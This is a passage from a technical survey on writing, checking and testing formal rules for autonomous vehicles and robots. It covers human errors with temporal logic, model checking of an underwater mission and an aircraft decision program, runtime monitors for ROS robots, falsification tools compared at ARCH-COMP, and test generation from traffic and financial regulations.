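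Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly, but they were usually wrong about specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that many people may have stopped after finding one winning plan. Accepting an invalid specification is a more dangerous mistake for an engineer reviewing safety rules than rejecting a valid one. Participants who knew formal methods were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

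The game is an artificial task that few people had practised, but the study still casts doubt on the common claim that people can readily interpret temporal logic. Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that made this claim, and none had tested it on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

### Common mistakes in writing LTL

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied people who had learned LTL. After an exploratory round with 90 students, they gave short translation questions to two further groups of students and to 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers:

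| Task | 57 students, 2021 | 29 researchers, 2021 | 11 students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| LTL to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

Writing a formula was much harder than explaining one. Some of the wrong formulas were correct for another reasonable reading of the English. "Blue will turn on", for example, may or may not allow the blue light to be on already. The most common real errors were these:

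- Leaving out "always" was the most common mistake in writing. The contact rule would become contact → distance ≥ 1000, which applies only at the first moment.
- When explaining formulas, half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 in 2022 treated "until" as if its second part need never happen. Etumi and colleagues point out that "until" has exactly this weaker meaning in FRET, so an engineer who uses both FRET and LTL has to remember two definitions.
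- Some people assumed that a proposition keeps its value unless the formula says otherwise. LTL makes no such assumption.

Students also often wrote G red U ¬red, apparently meaning that a red light stays on until it goes off. Greenman and colleagues call this formula unsatisfiable. But under the standard definition of "until", a trace satisfies it if the light is off at the first moment, because "until" then requires nothing of its first part. The formula therefore means "the light is off now", and a satisfiability check would not flag it.

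### Do examples help?

Greenman and colleagues published their questions and a classification of errors for use in teaching, but did not measure whether training with them improves people's formulas. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested a related remedy in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, a follow-up to the capture-the-flag study. They asked each of 55 people to judge whether ten specifications were valid. One group only read the specifications. The other two first had to draw either three routes that obeyed the specification and won or one that obeyed it and lost. For one of these two groups, software checked that each route obeyed the specification.

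| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. Each group had only 13 to 15 people after the researchers excluded those who had given up, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. This is not directly comparable with the earlier 45%, because guessing between two answers gives 50%.

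The routes help explain the result. Without feedback, 34% of them broke the specification they were supposed to illustrate. Correct routes did not always help either. People who wrongly accepted an invalid specification had usually drawn routes that obeyed it, but three winning routes do not show that every permitted route wins. Hurley and colleagues therefore suggest that software should look for revealing cases, such as runs that only just satisfy the specification, and show them to the reviewer.

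*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) presents software that chooses contrasting examples in this way. The software keeps a list of all the formulas up to a certain size that fit the examples so far. It then finds a trace that one formula accepts and another rejects, and asks the user whether that behaviour is acceptable. Each answer rules out at least one formula and often many. NeuroSTAR also uses traces that distinguish between formulas, but asks a language model to judge them.

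In the main example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. One candidate formula requires only that a delivery follows every pickup. The software shows the user a run with two pickups and then a delivery, and the user rejects the run, which eliminates this candidate. The software finds the right formula after 16 labelled traces if the user also gives a hint in ordinary language, or 20 without the hint.

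The software found all 36 target formulas when it compared all the remaining candidates, of which there were up to 5.1 million. After an initial ten traces, it needed an average of 6.2 more when any sequence of events was possible, and 2.5 more when the environment limited what could happen.

These results are promising, but Roy and Huang have not yet tested the method on people. The user was a program that always labelled traces correctly. The method discards every formula that disagrees with a label, so one mistake eliminates the right formula. If a person has a 95% chance of labelling each trace correctly and errors are independent, the chance of getting all 16 right is 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%. A version for real users would probably need to repeat questions or tolerate some contradictions.

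### Which faults need someone who knows the intent

Software can find a fault without human help when the fault creates a logical problem among the rules, such as a contradiction or a condition that can never arise. This sometimes catches a writing error by luck. If contacts always first appear at least 5,000 m away, a contact rule without "always" adds nothing, and a redundancy check that includes this assumption would flag it. But a contact rule with 100 m instead of 1,000 m passes all four checks and is easier to obey than the correct rule. Only someone who knows how much room the commander wanted can tell that it is wrong, although an example of a vehicle passing 150 m from a ship would make the error easy to notice.

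Choosing a repair also requires knowledge from outside the requirements. The aircraft's requirements did not determine whether the engineers should lower the wind limit, raise the speed limit or change the aircraft.

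## Checking behaviour against the rules: model checking and runtime monitors

Once engineers trust a formula, software can check the vehicle's behaviour against it. The software usually converts the formula into an automaton, which reads a run one step at a time and records whether the run has satisfied the rule so far. Model checking uses the automaton to check every run that a model of the system allows, while a runtime monitor uses it to check one actual run.

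In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart point out that checking a single run usually takes much less computation than checking every possible run. It also needs no model, so engineers can monitor a system without knowing its inner workings.

### An automaton for one rule

One rule of the underwater mission is that the vehicle takes no sample before it has successfully searched Area A. In LTL, this is the weak version of "until":

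(¬sampling U searched) ∨ G ¬sampling

The automaton for this rule has three states and starts in Waiting. Each entry in the table gives its next state:

| Current state | If "searched" is true | If only "sampling" is true | If neither is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Satisfied | Violated | Waiting |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

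The automaton stays in Satisfied after a successful search and in Violated after an early sample, because nothing that happens later can change either result.

### Model checking the five-goal mission

A model checker applies the rule to the mission orders in four steps:

1. Build the model. Its states are the five goals and the two endings, "mission complete" and "mission aborted". The outcome of each goal determines the next state. "Sampling" is true during Goal 2, and "searched" is true from the moment Goal 1 succeeds.
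2. Negate the formula. The automaton for the negated formula accepts exactly the runs that break the rule. For this rule, it is the automaton above with Violated as its only accepting state.
3. Combine the two. Each state of the combination is a pair, such as (Goal 3, Waiting), which gives the vehicle's current goal and the automaton's current state.
4. Search for a counterexample, which here is a path from (Goal 1, Waiting) to any pair that contains Violated. If no such path exists, every run of the model keeps the rule.

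There are 7 × 3 = 21 possible pairs, but the model checker reaches only 12. If the search of Area A succeeds, the automaton moves to Satisfied and stays there through the six remaining mission states. If the search fails, the vehicle skips the sampling, and the automaton stays in Waiting through the other five states. None of the 12 pairs contains Violated, so the orders obey the rule.

Now suppose that a planner wants a second sample whenever the search of Area B fails, and redirects that branch from Goal 4 to Goal 2. The change is harmless if the vehicle has already searched Area A. The model checker finds the other case in two steps:

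(Goal 1, Waiting) → search fails → (Goal 3, Waiting) → search fails → (Goal 2, Violated)

This counterexample shows the planner exactly which two failures lead to a forbidden sample.

The new branch also creates a loop, because the vehicle can sample, fail to search Area B, and sample again. This makes the number of possible sequences unlimited, so they cannot all be rehearsed. The model checker still finishes, because it has at most 21 pairs to visit.

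The loop also breaks the rule that the vehicle must eventually start its return. A violation of this rule is an endless run, which must repeat a state because the model is finite. The checker therefore searches for a reachable loop that never includes the return, and finds the one between Goals 2 and 3. A real vehicle would soon run out of power, but the model does not include power. The planner could add power to the model or limit the number of samples.

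### An aircraft's decisions

The most detailed use of this method on published rules comes from the Liverpool group that formalised the Rules of the Air. In 2011, Webster and colleagues modelled an unmanned aircraft's decision-making program, which they called the Executive, and checked it against the rules on head-on encounters, turns near an aerodrome and clearance to taxi. The model also represented the sensors, the navigation software and air traffic control. These could send messages at any time, so the checker covered every order in which the messages might arrive.

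The group wrote two versions of the Executive. The first was a simple model for SPIN, a widely used model checker, which checked each rule in milliseconds. The second was a program with 44 plans, written in Gwendolen, a language for software that represents its beliefs, goals and plans explicitly. Checking each rule took minutes or hours. This version is closer to a real system because the checker, Agent JPF, runs the program itself instead of a separate description of it.

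To test the method, the researchers changed the Executive so that it no longer prioritised avoiding other aircraft over following its route. Near an aerodrome, the aircraft started turning right to avoid an approaching aircraft, then immediately turned left to follow its route. The checker found this error when it checked the head-on rule.

In their 2014 study, Webster and colleagues used a larger Executive, which took the aircraft from the ramp at one airport to the ramp at another and exchanged messages with seven subsystems. They checked 23 properties, eight from the Rules of the Air and 15 from airmanship. Some of the airmanship properties would be too obvious to mention to a pilot, such as the requirement that the Executive stop trying to complete its mission once the mission is complete.

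The number 23 somewhat overstates how much they checked. Three different rules require pilots to turn right in a head-on encounter, to take all possible measures against collision and to avoid flying dangerously close to others. All three became the same formula:

G(B intruder → F B avoiding)

Here B means "the Executive believes that". The formula requires the Executive to switch to its avoidance phase at some point after it learns of an intruder. It does not include turning right, because the researchers assumed that the route planner would handle that. It also sets no deadline, so an Executive that reacted too late would satisfy it.

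### An error that simulation missed

The most valuable result came from an airmanship property about fuel, which requires the Executive to eventually delete any fuel level it stores. Otherwise, the Executive could hold two different levels at once and approve a route that needs more fuel than is available. The checker found a violation after 5 minutes 41 seconds and 28 states. The Executive received its fuel level at three points in the mission but deleted it at only two. The researchers added the missing deletion and repeated the check, which passed after almost two hours and 365 states.

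They had already flown this Executive in a flight simulator without noticing the error, because the simulated aircraft always had plenty of fuel. To find it in simulation, someone would have had to think of a flight in which the old fuel level was high enough for the route but the true level was not.

Simulation was more useful for checking the model itself. The researchers needed a model with positions and speeds to prove that the aircraft stays at least 500 feet from others. This model had one intruder approaching head-on at the same altitude. The checker went through about 1,000 detection ranges between 16,700 and 20,000 feet, and the aircraft maintained the 500-foot separation in every case.

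At the longest range, the closest approach was 1,129 feet in the model but only 820 feet in the simulator, partly because the model's aircraft changed direction instantly. When the researchers added a realistic turn rate of 0.83 degrees per second, the model's figure fell to 929 feet, and the property still held. That figure was still 109 feet higher than the simulator's. If the model's closest approach had been 550 feet, an error of that size would have hidden a violation.

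Adding detail to a model can make a check less thorough. A simple model can represent the sensor's report as a yes-or-no alert, so the checker tries both values whenever an alert is possible. A detailed model produces an alert only if its simulated aircraft come close enough, so the checker may never reach some of the Executive's decisions. Webster and colleagues therefore recommend using several models with different levels of detail. All of their checks assumed accurate sensors.

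### Five robots on one floor

Several robots moving at once are harder to check, because a collision may depend on the exact order of their actions. In *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca*, Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (2025) checked five robots whose paths crossed on a floor of 50 by 50 cells. They wrote the model in Timed Rebeca, a language for components that exchange messages over time. They also wrote matching robot software and ran it five times in simulation for each of six set-ups.

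Three set-ups passed the model check, and all 15 of their simulations succeeded. For one of these set-ups, the check covered 19,264 states and 43,814 transitions in 496 milliseconds. The checker found a collision in each of the other three set-ups, but five of their 15 simulations ended without one.

In one set-up, all five robots had the same speed and waiting time, so they tended to reach crossings together. Three of its five simulations succeeded. If robots collide in 40% of simulations of this set-up, a tester who runs five has about an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of seeing no collision. The model checker finds the collision regardless, because it tries every order of events the model allows.

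The agreement between the model and the simulations is encouraging, but partly a result of the method, because the researchers wrote both by hand and adjusted the model until it behaved like the software in selected cases. They used no physical robots. Galvão (2023), in *Uma abordagem para verificação de missões multi-robôs em alto nível no UPPAAL*, reduced the manual work by automatically generating models for the checker Uppaal from mission descriptions, and tested this on three missions.

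Size is the other limit. With ten robots, Trinh and colleagues' model had 434,615 states, and adding more robots or longer paths used up their laptop's 16 GB of memory.

State counts from different studies are hard to compare, partly because a checker usually stops at the first violation. Checking Trinh and colleagues' faulty set-ups took only 1,740 to 6,816 states, and checking Webster's faulty Executive took 28. The counts also depend on how a tool represents movement. *Verse* (2026) describes a tool that calculates all the positions moving agents could reach, and reports a check of seven agents that covered 37 states in 90 seconds. For a scenario with three cars, the tool explored 7 states with one method of calculating positions and 49 with a less precise one.

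### From automaton to monitor

A monitor cannot wait for the run to end before it gives a verdict, and it does not know what will happen next. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts:

- False: no continuation of the run could satisfy the formula.
- True: every continuation would satisfy it.
- Undecided: some continuations would satisfy it and others would not.

For the sampling rule, the three-state automaton is already a monitor. Waiting means undecided, Satisfied means true and Violated means false. If the log shows the vehicle searching Area A in the first two entries, succeeding in the third and taking a sample in the fourth, the verdicts are undecided, undecided, true and true. A verdict of true or false never changes, so the monitor can stop checking this rule after the third entry.

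For other formulas, software builds one automaton for the formula and another for its negation. In each, it marks the states from which the automaton could still accept some continuation. After every log entry, the verdict is false if the formula's automaton can no longer be in a marked state, and true if the negation's automaton can no longer be in one. Otherwise, it is undecided. The software then merges the two automata into the smallest machine that gives the same verdicts. Bauer and colleagues tried this on the formulas behind Dwyer's specification patterns, and almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) adapts the construction to a logic for systems in which several things happen at once.

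Such a monitor gives its verdict as soon as the log determines it, sometimes before the vehicle has broken any single rule. Suppose the commander requires the vehicle to take a sample at some point but forbids sampling after a failed search of Area A. If the search fails before the vehicle has taken a sample, a monitor checking both rules together immediately returns false, because the vehicle can no longer satisfy both. Separate monitors for the two rules would remain undecided, because the vehicle could still obey either rule on its own.

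### Why "eventually return" stays undecided

The liveness rule F home has no deadline, so no unfinished run can prove it false. A monitor can only return "undecided" until the vehicle arrives and "true" afterwards.

This changes when the mission ends. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) distinguishes a completed finite run, which LTLf describes, from the beginning of an ongoing run. Once the monitor receives a signal that the mission is over, it can apply the LTLf meaning and return false if the vehicle is not home. The same signal changes the verdict on the sampling rule from undecided to true if the vehicle never searched Area A successfully and never took a sample.

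If the vehicle sinks, however, it cannot send the signal, and a monitor on shore would remain undecided forever. A rule with a deadline, such as "home within six hours", avoids this problem.

For some rules, no finite run can settle the verdict. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives the example of a drone that must arrive at its destination and leave it infinitely often. Any finite number of visits is compatible with both success and failure, so a monitor for this rule would be useless. Missing information can also prevent a verdict. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts for monitors that cannot observe every proposition, including one for rules that they will never see violated.

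### Delayed verdicts for measurements

The same problem arises in STL monitoring, where a rule's numerical robustness can depend on measurements that have not been taken yet. The monitor can still calculate the lowest and highest robustness the run could end with.

Suppose the vehicle must come within 500 m of its partner in the first 60 minutes. The robustness is 500 minus the shortest distance between them in that time, in metres. It cannot exceed 500, since a distance cannot be negative.

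| Minute | Closest distance so far | Possible robustness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 m | −1,500 to 500 | undecided |
| 30 | 700 m | −200 to 500 | undecided |
| 41 | 400 m | 100 to 500 | true |
| 60 | 400 m | 100 | true |

The monitor can give a verdict at minute 41, but it cannot compute the exact robustness until minute 60. If the vehicle had stayed more than 500 m away, the monitor could not have given a verdict until the hour ended.

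A monitor can often decide sooner if it is given the vehicles' maximum speed. If they are 5,000 m apart at minute 55 and can approach each other at no more than 4 m/s, they can close at most 1,200 m in the remaining five minutes. They cannot meet in time, so the monitor can return false at once. This verdict depends on the assumed speed, which could be wrong in a strong current.

Rules with "always" behave in the opposite way. A monitor reports a violation of the contact rule at the first bad reading but can confirm success only at the end. When a rule combines both operators, the monitor may report even violations late. For example, a vehicle that takes its last navigation fix at minute 100 does not violate the rule G[0,210] F[0,30] fix until just after minute 130. By then its position estimate may be poor, so the commander would probably want a warning much earlier.

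### Monitors for robots

Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which separate programs exchange messages. Several tools can monitor these messages, and they differ mainly in how engineers write the rules:

| Tool | Input | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| RTAMT | STL formulas | robustness values as well as verdicts |
| FRET with Ogma and Copilot | structured English | automatic generation of monitoring programs for ROS 2 |
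| ROSMonitoring | any language for which someone supplies a checking program | the ability to block messages that would break a rule |

RTLola, another monitoring tool, also has an adapter for ROS messages. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends ROSMonitoring to ROS 2 actions, which are tasks that take time, such as driving to a position. One program sends a goal to another, which accepts or rejects it, reports progress and returns a result. This exchange uses five separate message channels, and earlier versions of ROSMonitoring could not match messages to their goals.

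When the monitor blocks a forbidden goal, it sends a rejection to the program that requested it, because that program would wait forever if the message were simply deleted. If the robot has already accepted the goal, the monitor has to send a cancellation, because hiding the progress reports would not stop the robot.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested this on a simulated robot with wheels, an arm and a gripper. Independent programs control the driving and the arm, and neither has full information about the other. Three LTL rules coordinate them:

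- The robot may start driving only if its arm is folded or in a carrying position.
- While the robot is driving, it must not accept a new arm movement.
- While the robot is driving, it must not accept a request to open the gripper.

In one scenario, the robot carried a box and received a request to open its gripper after driving 2 m. It dropped the box when it ran without the monitor, but with the monitor it rejected the request and continued to its destination. In the other scenario, the monitor blocked an arm movement in the same way. The researchers did not test a request to start driving with the arm extended.

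The three rules also leave a gap. Suppose the robot accepts a request to move its arm while standing still, then receives a request to drive before the arm has visibly moved. Both requests obey the rules, but the robot then drives while its arm extends. A rule that the arm must stay folded or in a carrying position throughout the drive would cover this case. To enforce it, the monitor would have to cancel running actions as well as reject new ones.

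### What monitoring costs

Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured how much monitoring slowed very short actions that calculated number sequences. With one pair of programs, monitoring added about 5 to 8 milliseconds per action for the sequence lengths they plotted. Across all 7,600 combinations of settings, the median run took 6.5 times as long with monitoring. In the largest test, 400 actions took 8.8 seconds with monitoring and 0.9 seconds without it.

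The ratio is high mainly because each action took only about 2 milliseconds. A drive across a room takes far longer, so the relative overhead would probably be much smaller. But the overhead also grows with the number and size of the messages, and a long drive may produce many progress reports. The figures exclude the time needed to evaluate a formula, because the checking program always answered "allowed" without evaluating one. They also exclude delays between simultaneous actions, because the actions ran one after another. Simultaneous actions would have to share one connection to the checking program and could delay each other.

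Monitoring a recorded log avoids these delays but cannot prevent a violation. Webster and colleagues mention that Barringer, Groce, Havelund and Smith used runtime verification to analyse logs of spacecraft telemetry. The analysis uses none of the spacecraft's computing power because the spacecraft has already sent the data.

### Monitoring what a proof assumes

A proof by model checking covers every run of the model, but it does not cover behaviour that the model leaves out. A monitor checks the real system, but only in the runs it observes, and its verdicts can be wrong if the software misjudges a proposition. Engineers can combine the two methods by monitoring the assumptions on which a proof depends. Desai and colleagues, whose work Paltrinieri and Ferrando cite, checked a model of a robot's high-level software and then monitored the model's assumptions about the low-level controllers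 while the robot ran.

In the underwater mission, the contact rule was realizable only under assumptions about how ships move and how far away they first appear. A monitor can check these assumptions using the vehicle's own measurements. If a boat first appears at 500 m, the monitor reports that the proof no longer applies, even though the vehicle's software may be working as designed. The commander still has to decide what the vehicle should do.

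## Using the rules to search for failures, and what a passed test shows

A monitor can report a violation only if one happens in the run it observes, and an ordinary mission may never come close to breaking a rule. Falsification is a deliberate search for a run that breaks a rule. Engineers usually do this in a simulator, where collisions are harmless and thousands of runs are practical.

### The search loop

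Falsification repeats four steps:

1. Software proposes a scenario, which consists of starting conditions and inputs over time.
2. A simulator runs the scenario.
3. A monitor calculates the rule's robustness. It serves as the test oracle, meaning that it decides whether the run passed.
4. If the robustness is negative, the search has found a counterexample and stops. Otherwise, the software uses the scores so far to propose a scenario that is likely to score lower.

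*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The formula is `G[0,20] (speed ≤ 120)`, so the robustness is 120 minus the top speed in that time. A scenario consists of ten numbers, which set the accelerator at seven moments and the brake at three, spaced evenly over 50 seconds. Software fills in the values between these moments.

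In one scenario, the accelerator is fully pressed at the first three moments (0, 8.3 and 16.7 seconds) and released from the fourth (25 seconds) onwards. The brake stays off. The car reaches 119.6 within the first 20 seconds, which gives a robustness of about 0.42. It exceeds 120 shortly afterwards, when the rule no longer applies.

The score depends on the speed at 20 seconds, when the accelerator was already being released, so a natural next proposal is to keep it pressed throughout. The car then reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds and the robustness is −0.21, which makes this run a counterexample.

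### Where the search stalls

The loop works well only if the score changes as scenarios get closer to a violation. With the underwater vehicle's contact rule, a ship that stays out of detection range has no effect on the score, whether it passes 6 km or 60 km away, so the score can't guide the search toward a violation. An engineer can fix this by adding a term for the distance to the nearest ship, detected or not.

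In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) made a similar repair to the rule that a car must stay on the drivable area. The basic score is the area of the car that lies outside. Once the whole car is outside, this score stays the same however far the car goes, so they added the square of the car's distance from the drivable area.

Mixed units cause a different problem. One rule for the simulated car is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first four. The robustness is the larger of two numbers:

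- the peak engine speed minus 3,000
- 35 minus the peak speed of the car in the first four seconds.

If the engine peaks at 3,400, the first number is 400. The second number is 15 if the car peaks at 20, and 1 if it peaks at 34. The score is 400 in both cases, so it doesn't show that the car almost reached the speed limit in the second case.

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes ForeSee, a tool that addresses this problem. It measures some parts of the formula numerically and treats the others as true or false, so it never has to compare engine revolutions with road speed. A tree search chooses which parts to measure.

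A search can test many rules at once by joining them with "and" and looking for a violation of the combination. ConBO-LS, a search method in the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox, removes each rule from the combination once it finds a case that violates it, then continues with the rest.

If the rules have priorities, the search should also prefer serious failures to minor ones. Chang and colleagues measure seriousness with an "error value". A rule with m rules below it in priority has a weight of 2^m, and the error value of a run is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks. In the rescue example, the weights are 8 for rescue, 2 each for the contact and lane rules, and 1 for punctuality. Staying away from the sinking boat scores 8, approaching from open water scores 3, and approaching along the lane scores 5. Under the rulebook, the two approaches were incomparable, partly because the one along the lane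 kept slightly further from the boat. The error value ranks the lane approach as worse because it depends only on which rules a run breaks, not on how far it breaks them.

Other tools give the search more guidance. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning and rewards each step of a run according to how much it contributes to a violation, rather than scoring only the finished run. ATheNA lets an engineer write an extra score based on knowledge of the system. When simulations take hours, ARIsTEO learns a faster approximation of the simulator, searches that approximation, and checks any failure on the original.

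### How the tools compare

ARCH-COMP is an annual comparison of verification software. In its 2026 falsification category, each tool had ten attempts to find a simulation that breaks each rule, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. The next table shows the average number of simulations per successful attempt for four rules with a fixed input format, with the success rate in brackets if it was below ten out of ten. GLLMPro uses the language model GPT-5 to propose scenarios.

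| Rule | Random inputs | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | none (0/10) | 31 | 473 (8/10) | 1 | 1,132 (5/10) |
| After changing into fourth gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 seconds | 48 | 23 | 40 | 161 | 37 |
| If the engine stays below 3,000, speed stays below 50 for 8 seconds | 472 | 53 | 252 | 317 (9/10) | 782 (6/10) |
| A nested rule about gaps between five cars | 37 | 5 | 52 | 251 (7/10) | 32 |

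The best tool depends on the rule, and Khandait and colleagues decline to name one as best overall. GLLMPro found a violation of the speed rule in its first simulation every time, but it needed over three times as many simulations as random testing to find one of the gear rule.

The tools also ran under different conditions. CRLFal stopped after 100 simulations, while Ψ-TaLiRo had to divide 1,500 simulations among all the rules for a given model. ATheNA's team studied the models beforehand to write its extra scores. For the speed rule, they rewarded scenarios with high accelerator and low brake values, but ATheNA found no violation in ten attempts.

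Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared their own language-model tool, LLM-Falsifier, with the 2025 results. The tool gives the model the names of the inputs, the formula, the simulated outputs and the moment that determined the score. It ranked first on 14 of 21 rules, including two ties, although they limited it to 100 simulations. On six rules, its first proposal was a counterexample in all ten attempts.

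A language model can infer from the words "throttle" and "speed" that pressing the accelerator is a good start, whereas a numerical optimiser has no information about which inputs to try before its first simulation. The benchmarks have also been public for years, so they may have been in the model's training data. The advantage disappears on less intuitive problems. For one rule about a neural-network controller, LLM-Falsifier succeeded in one attempt out of ten, while random inputs succeeded in all ten after an average of 39 simulations.

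A search may find no violation only because it used the wrong tool. In 2025, a tool called FReaK found a violation of a rule about the pressure in a steam condenser in all ten attempts, after an average of 45 simulations. FReaK did not take part in 2026, and none of the tools that tried the rule that year found a violation.

Counterexamples need checking too. The competition's validator rejected some of ARIsTEO's counterexamples because the throttle angle was exactly 61.2 degrees and the rules required it to be lower. The tested angles were slightly lower, but the file format had rounded them up. Engineers who want to replay a failure should therefore store the exact inputs.

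### Describing a family of scenarios

Describing a scenario for a car at a junction takes more than ten numbers. Scenic is a programming language for describing such scenarios. A Scenic program specifies which objects are present, where they may start and how they behave, and gives ranges for some values. In an example by Chang and colleagues, the car under test drives straight across a four-way junction and brakes if anything comes within a certain distance, which can range from 10 to 20 m. Another car approaches at 7 to 10 m/s.

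VerifAI, a companion toolkit, chooses values from these ranges, runs the simulation and can use the score to choose the next values. A short program can therefore produce thousands of different tests. For the underwater mission, a program could place a drifting boat 500 to 5,000 m from the vehicle and have it start its engine at a random time.

ScenicRules combines Scenic programs with 19 ranked driving rules. Some of the scenarios are near-accidents that the researchers reconstructed from collision reports with the help of a language model. The violation score for collisions is based on kinetic energy, so a fast impact scores worse than a slow one.

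Another published score appears to be wrong. Its rule requires a minimum time to collision with other vehicles, but the score measures acceleration. The formula is identical to part of the previous rule's score, so it was probably copied by mistake, and the software may use the right one. A search guided by the published formula would look for hard acceleration instead of near misses.

### Finding the same situation in recordings

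The simulator itself may cause a failure in simulation. For example, a detector may miss a pedestrian only because the simulated image looks artificial. In *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs*, Kim, Shanker and colleagues (2025) therefore search real recordings for stretches that match the scenario, so that engineers can test the system on real sensor data.

They define a match by two conditions. The recorded starting positions must be possible under the Scenic program, and each object must then do something that the program allows in its situation. In their example, a car follows its lane until it comes within a certain distance of a stationary car, then changes lane. The program picks that distance at random between 1 and 15 m:

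- A recorded car that changes lane 7 m behind the stationary car matches.
- A car that is still in its lane at 7 m also matches, because the chosen distance could be shorter.
- A car that changes lane at 20 m does not match, because no permitted distance is that long.

The software converts the program into state machines and checks whether they could have produced the recorded behaviour. Kim and colleagues report that this method is more accurate than commercial vision-language models and orders of magnitude faster. If nothing matches, the recordings contain no example of the scenario, and engineers know what data to collect next.

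The search uses only labels, such as positions and lanes, and not the images themselves. In an earlier version for single images, *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021), the software matched some images whose labels fitted the scenario although the images did not. A recording also cannot react to the system under test, so it can show whether a detector misses a pedestrian, but not what would have happened if the car had braked earlier.

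### Tests from the text of the law

Early test generators for automated driving mostly checked whether the car arrived without a collision. In 2022, Yang Sun and colleagues introduced LawBreaker, which searches for violations of traffic law. It looks for different ways of breaking each law, since a law with several conditions can be broken for several reasons. They wrote Chinese traffic laws as formulas and tested Apollo, an open-source driving system, in a simulator. They reported 14 violations, and 173 of the test cases caused accidents.

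LawBreaker needed people to write the formulas. Newer tools use language models to get from the text to a test. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe two of them:

- TARGET starts from a traffic rule. A language model translates the rule into a small, restricted language, and software checks the result. A search then finds a suitable route on the map and fills in the remaining values.
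- SAFE starts from accident reports, including sketches of the road. A language model extracts who was involved and what happened, and software turns this into a scenario that reproduces or varies the crash.

The two approaches complement each other, because a crash report may describe a situation that the people who wrote the rules never considered. In both, the restricted format limits what the model can produce and lets people check its output before the simulation starts.

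Xue, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements*, also have language models design the format. Three models each propose the concepts needed for a field such as finance, and the method keeps those that at least two propose. A model then rewrites each regulation as "if … then" requirements, and software generates tests from them, including tests of values at and around each threshold. For the contact rule, such tests would place a ship at 999, 1,000 and 1,001 m.

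The reported average F1 scores, which combine accuracy and completeness, were 91.7% for finance, 92.7% for automotive and 87.2% for electric power. Generating and reviewing the financial tests took 2.5 hours, compared with at least 5.7 hours for the alternatives.

One of their own examples shows why the review matters. A New York Stock Exchange rule defines a block as at least 10,000 shares, or shares with a total market value of at least $200,000. The generated requirement replaces the market value with "Price = $200,000 or more". If "price" means the price of one share, 5,000 shares at $50 each, worth $250,000, form a block under the rule but not under the requirement. A test generated from this requirement could fail a correct system.

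### Making a system show what it can do

Testers use falsification to look for failures, but they may instead want to see a system perform a particular manoeuvre, which it might avoid if it has an easier route to its goal. In the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars, organisers placed barriers and parked cars so that a vehicle could reach its parking space only by reversing and pulling in repeatedly.

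*Synthesis of Static Test Environments for Observing Sequence-like Behaviors in Autonomous Systems* (Badithela and Murray, 2021) automates this kind of design. The system receives only its goal. The tester also has a list of waypoints the system should visit in order, written in the form of the Ordered Visit pattern. The method represents possible positions as nodes of a graph and possible moves as its edges, then chooses edges to block.

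Suppose the underwater vehicle starts at S and has to reach its recovery position R, and the tester wants it to pass through two narrow channels, first W1 and then W2. The original graph has these edges:

S → W1, S → W2, S → R, W1 → W2, W1 → R, W2 → R

Blocking S → W2, S → R and W1 → R leaves one route, S → W1 → W2 → R. The vehicle can still complete its mission, but only by going through both channels in the right order.

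In larger graphs, many sets of blocked edges would work, but some would leave the vehicle no choice of route. The method therefore keeps as many separate routes as possible. It treats the graph as a network of pipes, each edge with a capacity of one, and maximises the flow through the waypoints in order. Badithela and Murray prove that, under their assumptions, the algorithm finds such an environment and restricts the system as little as possible.

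The method assumes that the tester can block any move, even in only one direction. The example uses one-way restrictions on a grid, but a concrete barrier blocks both directions. The obstacles also stay fixed during the test, but in some graphs no fixed set of obstacles works, and the environment has to respond to the system's moves.

### Which rules the tests have exercised

Suppose the underwater vehicle completes 500 simulated missions without breaking a rule. If ships appeared in only 40 of them, the other 460 provide no evidence about how it keeps its distance from ships. Testers therefore need to measure coverage, meaning how much of the rule set the tests have exercised:

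- Each rule applied at least once. For the lane rule, the vehicle was outbound and within 1,000 m of the lane, so it had to be at least 20 m deep.
- Each exception took effect at least once. For the rescue exception, one test has a boat in distress and another has a boat that is merely drifting. A third could have the people rescued by someone else while the vehicle is still approaching, so that it has to turn back.
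- Each pair of rules that can conflict did so at least once. For example, the vehicle is 1,100 m from the lane and 5 m deep when a ship approaches from the open sea. Retreating from the ship takes it towards the lane, so it has to dive first.

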